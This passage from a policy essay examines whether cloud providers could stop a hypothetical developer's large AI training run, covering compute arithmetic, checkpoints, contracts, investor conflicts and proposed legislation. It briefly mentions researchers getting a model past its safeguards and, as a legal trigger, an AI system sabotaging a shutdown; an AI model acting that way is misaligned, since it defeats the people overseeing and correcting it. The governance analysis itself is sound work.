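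If Larkspur trained parts of the model on three clouds at once, each provider would see a much smaller customer and learn less about the work. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), this is hard to detect unless providers share information, and identity checks and monitoring are not developing fast enough to deal with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training methods keep improving, the ability to detect the largest runs could erode within a decade. So far the evidence is for models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which start-ups trained across continents. Leading models are generally much larger.

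### How much of the run 30 days allows

Assume that each of Larkspur's chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The length of the run then follows from two steps:

- 25,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations = 10¹⁹ operations a second.
- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 10¹⁹ a second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

The share that Larkspur can still complete depends on which power AWS uses:

| What AWS does | How long the chips keep running | Share of the whole run |
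|---|---|---|
| **Suspends the account at once** | Minutes | Almost none |
| **Treats the model as prohibited content and waits two business days** | 2 days or more | About 2% or more |
| **Ends the contract on 30 days' notice** | 30 days | About 26% |

The date of the notice matters as much as its length. If AWS gives notice on day 1, Larkspur completes about a quarter of the run before the contract ends. If AWS gives notice on day 60, the run continues to day 90 and is 78% complete. If the notice comes on day 86 or later, Larkspur can finish the model. Evidence of danger is likely to build up as the model becomes more capable, so AWS might well have its strongest reasons to act when a month's notice is too short to stop the run.

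A richer developer with 100,000 of the same chips could finish the run in 29 days, so 30 days' notice given on the first day would not stop it. To stop the run early, AWS would have to suspend the account under section 4.1, and Larkspur could then dispute whether AWS had acted reasonably.

A provider can suspend only part of a customer's service. Heim and colleagues mention switching off only the computation in question, or reducing the number of chips while the provider investigates. The AWS agreement allows partial suspension. If AWS left Larkspur with 2,500 chips, ten more days of investigation would advance the run by less than 1%.

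### Checkpoints and moving elsewhere

Switching off the chips doesn't destroy the model, because developers regularly save checkpoints to disk. A checkpoint contains the partly trained model's current parameters and the other settings the training software needs to resume. If Larkspur saves one every hour, it loses at most an hour of computing in a sudden suspension.

Whether Larkspur can reach that disk depends on how AWS ends the service. If AWS gives 30 days' notice, Larkspur can keep training until the notice period ends and then collect the latest checkpoint. After a suspension or an immediate termination, the agreement doesn't guarantee Larkspur access to the disk. AWS could keep storage open during a suspension, but Larkspur could then copy the checkpoint and take it elsewhere.

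Even locking the disk may fail, because a careful customer probably keeps a backup somewhere else. A 16-terabyte checkpoint would take less than four hours to copy over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. AWS also couldn't give the checkpoint to a government unless the law or a binding order required it to.

Suppose AWS suspends Larkspur on day 60, when the training run is 52% complete. To resume, Larkspur would need another large group of connected chips, and its engineers would have to adapt the software to them. A second provider with 25,000 similar chips could finish the run in 56 days, while one with 12,500 would need 111 days. The main effect of the suspension might be the weeks Larkspur loses finding that provider. Parler was offline for five weeks while it looked for a new host, and it needed only ordinary servers, which are much easier to find than thousands of AI chips.

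The second provider might not know about the first. If Larkspur left AWS after 30 days of training, it would have used about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP there, well below 10²⁶. A rule based only on the total at each provider would miss the run. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers also record the rate of computing. At 10¹⁹ operations a second, Larkspur would stand out in its first week, but the new provider would still need AWS to explain why Larkspur had moved.

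Checkpoints also make a mistaken suspension less harmful to the developer. If AWS stops Larkspur for a week, keeps the checkpoint safe and finds nothing wrong, Larkspur loses the week, plus perhaps an hour of computing, but can continue from almost the same point. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour for each chip, AWS could still charge $8.4 million in rent for that week. Railway's customers had no comparable protection, because they could not recover the hours when their sites were unreachable.

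This is a good argument for a short suspension with the data locked and preserved, rather than immediate termination. A suspension gives AWS time to examine evidence without letting the run continue or destroying months of lawful work. Neither a suspension nor any other action by a single provider would stop a developer who already had a copy elsewhere.

### Runs beyond the standard terms

Larkspur accepted AWS's standard terms, which is unusual for a customer with a training run this large. Some developers train in their own data centres, where no outside provider can suspend them. Google is both a provider and a developer, so it would have to enforce its AUP against its own researchers.

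Others rent chips under negotiated contracts. CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its agreements with OpenAI at about $22.4 billion and said the latest would power the training of OpenAI's most advanced models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed a multibillion-dollar deal to build and run its Claude models on CoreWeave's chips, but the companies did not disclose the precise financial terms.

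Two of CoreWeave's negotiated contracts are public in edited form. They can be compared with CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), which apply to ordinary customers:

| | Ordinary customers | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspension for breaking the AUP** | Immediate | Not on that ground alone | Not allowed |
| **Ending the contract for breaking the AUP** | Can cancel reserved chips from the end of the month | Only for a material breach that Meta hasn't cured after notice | Not allowed |
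| **Access to the customer's data** | Can read information to enforce the terms | To provide the service or obey the law | Only to meet legal demands |
| **Government action** | Can disclose information on a valid request | Can suspend if a demand, order or request requires it | Can suspend on an express order or a binding demand |

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, gives CoreWeave almost none of the powers AWS has over Larkspur. CoreWeave may not suspend service "at any time for any reason" outside a short list of exceptions. These are mainly legal orders, binding demands from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave, agreed maintenance, events beyond its control and unpaid bills, and they don't include a credible warning about a dangerous model.

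CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI includes an acceptable use policy but gives CoreWeave little power to enforce it. If OpenAI uses the chips unlawfully or in breach of the policy, CoreWeave's only remedy is to have OpenAI cover the cost of claims brought by third parties, and it specifically has no right to terminate. Even if CoreWeave ends the contract for another reason, it generally has to keep providing the service for a further period. The public copy of the contract omits the length of that period.

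CoreWeave would also have trouble learning about a problem. It has no right to assess OpenAI's data to see whether a legal requirement applies to the data, and it may collect only statistics about its own performance, such as uptime and how much of its capacity is in use. CoreWeave could tell from those statistics that the chips were busy, but not what OpenAI was training.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta leaves CoreWeave more room to act. Violating the acceptable use policy breaches the contract, and CoreWeave may monitor how Meta uses the service. But CoreWeave can suspend Meta immediately only for emergency maintenance, to protect its own or its suppliers' systems, to comply with a government demand, or over a payment issue. None of these grounds covers a model that endangers the public but not those systems. CoreWeave would have to give notice of a material breach and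 wait for a cure period, again of undisclosed length, while the run continued.

A developer that commits billions of dollars has an understandable reason to insist on such terms, since a mistaken suspension could delay its main product by weeks. The two contracts show that a customer with enough bargaining power can get a provider to remove the clauses that would be used against Larkspur. The developers with the most bargaining power are likely to be the ones training the largest models. Both contracts come from one provider, however, so they don't show what every large developer has negotiated.

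## Whether cloud companies should make that decision alone

AWS's standard terms might let it suspend Larkspur's training run within minutes, without outside approval. Providers could instead publish a common standard for dangerous runs and let independent reviewers apply it, or the law could require providers to stop a run when a regulator orders them to.

| | Private discretion | Industry standard with outside review | Legal duty to obey a regulator |
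|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the danger criteria** | Each provider, in its own terms | Providers and outside experts, in a published text | Legislators, or a regulator they authorise |
| **Who applies them** | The provider | Reviewers who don't work for it | The regulator |
| **Who pays if a harmless run stops** | Mostly the customer | Whoever the standard names | Mostly the customer, unless the law provides compensation |
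| **How the customer appeals** | To the provider, then to an arbitrator or court | To a second group of reviewers, then to an arbitrator or court | To the regulator, then to a court |

If a run is dangerous and nobody stops it, the public bears most of the cost under all three arrangements.

### Reasons to let providers decide

Of the three options, only private discretion exists now. AWS has a contract with Larkspur and controls the chips, so it could act on a warning the same day. A legislature might need years to create a regulator with the same power.

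Governments can also act quickly. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026, about a day after a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. It did so by private letter, with no public procedure. A regulator that had to publish its criteria and hear from the developer first would be slower, so private companies' speed is an advantage mainly over regulators that follow a fair process.

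It also helps that few companies can rent out 25,000 connected chips, because a handful of decisions could affect most of the developers that don't own their data centres. But if those companies wrongly refuse a developer, it may have nowhere else to go.

There is also a strong moral argument for letting a provider withdraw its own services. If AWS's staff believed that Larkspur's model could cause an epidemic, it would be odd to require them to keep the chips running until an official wrote to them. But this argument doesn't show that the provider should decide whether the run can continue elsewhere.

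### Expertise, competition and the cost of mistakes

Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists in biology and in testing AI. A team that mostly handles spam and phishing reports is unlikely to include them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ researchers who could test a model, largely because they build models themselves. CoreWeave mainly rents out chips, so it has less of a conflict of interest but also less reason to employ such researchers. The providers best able to assess Larkspur's model are therefore Larkspur's competitors. Even they would have little evidence unless Larkspur shared its test results.

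Competition also discourages a provider from cutting off a customer, because it has little reason to refuse one it expects its rivals to accept. At $2 an hour for each chip, Larkspur pays $1.2 million a day. If AWS drops it on day 40 of a 116-day run, a rival could earn about $91 million by taking over the remaining 76 days. AWS would lose that money, and the model would still exist by the end of the year.

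A rough calculation shows how far a provider's interests can differ from everyone else's. Suppose that:

- a week's pause costs $8.4 million in rent for idle chips;
- the warning has a 5% chance of being right;
- if it is right, the pause has a 50% chance of preventing the harm.

The pause then prevents the harm 2.5% of the time, so it is worth its $8.4 million cost if the harm would exceed $336 million ($8.4 million divided by 0.025). An engineered epidemic could easily cost more than that, even after counting what the delay costs Larkspur beyond the rent.

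AWS, though, would bear little of the harm from a suspension or an epidemic. It could keep charging Larkspur during the suspension, and it would pay for an epidemic only if victims sued and won. Its decision could depend more on press coverage or the risk of losing the customer than on these harms, so it could stop too many runs or too few.

### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's initial public offering, according to a November 2026 filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the proposed price of $70 to $78 a share, Amazon's stake would be worth about $135 billion to $150 billion and Google's $125 billion to $140 billion. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its share to 23.8%. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital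 de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon had promised to invest up to another $20 billion and Google up to another $30 billion, though Google had already invested part of that sum.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so the companies can't use them to direct its safety policy, but they still have a financial interest in it. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion. If AWS suspended one of Anthropic's training runs and the price fell 10% from $74, Amazon would lose about $14 billion on paper.

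Cloud companies also earn money by supplying Anthropic. Anthropic has committed $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to AWS over ten years and $31 billion to Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, up to $120.5 billion for computing.

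Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that Amazon and Google's cloud platforms handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, about $2.16 billion, and kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar. Both companies also sell models that compete with Anthropic's. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". It added that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much computing they give it.

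These interests conflict. As an investor and a supplier, Amazon loses money if a run stops, but as a rival it may gain. There's no reason to expect the two to cancel out. AWS might be too lenient with a developer in which Amazon owns a large stake, and too strict with one like Larkspur, in which it has no stake. No published case shows a cloud company suspending an AI developer to help its own models, but such a case would be hard to recognise because the companies don't have to publish their reasons.

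### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

The phone call in June 2026 shows how this can complicate even a sincere warning. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had just released, to do cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5.

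Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back worldwide after 19 days.

The government disclosed no specific threat, and the evidence was disputed from the start. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders said the same in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, thought the information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

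Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic, so its willingness to raise the problem suggests that its concern was genuine, but it also had a competing product. Outsiders can't tell how much either fact mattered, and they couldn't have told if AWS itself had suspended Anthropic. The parallel with Larkspur is imperfect because the order went to the developer rather than to a cloud company, and it concerned finished models.

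The order also changed how other developers responded to officials. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat behind such requests. AWS's customer agreement allows it to drop Larkspur. If an official asked it to do so, AWS might have less reason to resist than OpenAI had, because the model would belong to another company.

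### What past and present proposals ask of providers

In its 2023 blueprint, *Governing AI*, Microsoft proposed that a new agency license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. A provider would have needed to meet security standards to get a licence. For AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, the data centre would also have supplied a second emergency brake in case the system's own brake failed. Under this plan, a government would have set the criteria instead of companies. The plan would also have suited Microsoft, which could afford a licence more easily than a small competitor.

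In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that included a more specific duty. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer rented enough computing to train a model above the bill's size threshold. Operators would have been largely free to decide when to use this ability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

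The main current proposal is aimed at developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down an AI system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the procedure:

- The order must be proportionate, so officials might start by reducing the system's computing power or disabling one capability.
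- The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but must obey in the meantime.
- It can later challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington.
- Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

This is much closer to due process than the June letter was, but the summary lists no compensation for a company that obeys a mistaken order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials would be more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop an emergency. He also expected companies to meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety, an objection that applies to an industry standard too.

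The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would add independent audits of AI companies and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

The government also has a framework for reviewing new models before release, but it hasn't published the text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that this leaves unclear which models the framework covers and even who has access to it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether cloud companies are expected to do anything under it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He wants Congress to attach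 conditions to that power, including mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

An American export rule already restricts what data centres may do for AI developers. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. The rule also covers chips already in place, so a foreign data centre must get authorisation before it starts serving such a customer above the limit. Without authorisation, the operator has to keep the customer below the limit or turn it away.

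A provider can apply this rule without knowing anything about AI safety, because the rule depends on who owns the customer and how much computing it gets. The rule therefore wouldn't affect Larkspur if it were American, however dangerous its model, but a Chinese developer of harmless weather models could need a licence.

The rule also shows that legal duties can be unpredictable. The Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now holds that renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Providers that relied on the earlier advice may therefore face penalties.

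Suppliers can also impose rules on cloud companies. Tom's Hardware reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole* that Nvidia told data centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Cloud companies would have to pass this condition on to their own customers.

### One warning under three arrangements

Suppose that on day 40 of Larkspur's run, when it is 35% complete, three biologists publish a test of an earlier Larkspur model. The model correctly explained several steps in making a dangerous virus. Larkspur replies that the same steps are in textbooks. Nobody outside the company has tested the new model, so the biologists' warning is credible but unproven.

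**Private discretion.** AWS's executives read the biologists' report and decide what to do. They could suspend the account that evening, ask Larkspur for test results, or do nothing, and could probably defend any of these choices. They don't have to say what evidence would change their minds. If they suspend the account, Larkspur can write to AWS and then start arbitration, but the run might have finished before an arbitrator rules. If the warning was wrong, Larkspur pays for most of the delay. If the warning was right and AWS did nothing, AWS might never have to explain why.

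Suppose the large providers have agreed on an industry standard under which a documented test by qualified people triggers a seven-day pause. AWS stops the chips and locks the latest checkpoint without deleting it. Reviewers with no financial ties to Larkspur or its rivals then test the checkpoint. The pause lapses unless they extend it, and Larkspur can appeal to a second group of reviewers. AWS waives the $8.4 million in rent, which gives it a reason not to pause a rival's run on a weak pretext.

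Domain names have had a similar system since 1999. A company that accuses someone of registering its trademark as a domain name in bad faith can take the dispute to an outside panel. The registrar locks the name so that the owner can't transfer it, but the website stays up while the panel decides. These cases usually take around two months, half the length of Larkspur's run, and a panel can decide them from documents. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology is harder, and a week may not be enough.

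The standard would have other weaknesses. Larkspur could take a backup to a provider that hadn't signed up. The largest developers would have to accept the standard in their negotiated contracts, and OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave suggests they might refuse. An agreement among competitors to turn away the same customer is also suspect under antitrust law, particularly if that customer competes with several of them. Leaving the decision to independent reviewers would reduce that problem but might not remove it.

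**Legal duty.** The biologists send their report to a regulator, which can order every provider in the country to pause the run. Larkspur then can't switch to its backup provider, though it could still look abroad. AWS no longer has to choose between safety and $91 million, because its domestic rivals can't take the customer either. Larkspur can ask the regulator to reconsider and then go to court. It would probably bear the cost of a false alarm, and it would depend on the regulator to have good judgement and no grudge against it.

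No American measure described here would clearly give a regulator that power over Larkspur. The whole run would cost about $139 million in rent, which is above the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million. But the bill covers only systems that a company already offers to others and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Its emergency powers also apply only after something has gone wrong, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown. A warning that people might misuse a model still in training wouldn't qualify. An order like the one in June could bar Larkspur's foreign employees from the model, but its American staff could keep training it.

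For an unproven warning, a mixture of these arrangements is probably best. AWS should be able to pause the run for a few days on its own judgement, because waiting could be dangerous and a week adds only about 6% to the length of the run. It shouldn't be able to keep the run stopped for months without someone else's agreement, given how little it knows and how much it may stand to gain or lose. Until a regulator exists, reviewers could decide on longer pauses, provided that Larkspur's contract requires it to let them test the model. They would also have to test it again later, because a checkpoint that seems harmless on day 47 is barely a third of the way through training, and the finished model may be able to do things the checkpoint can't.
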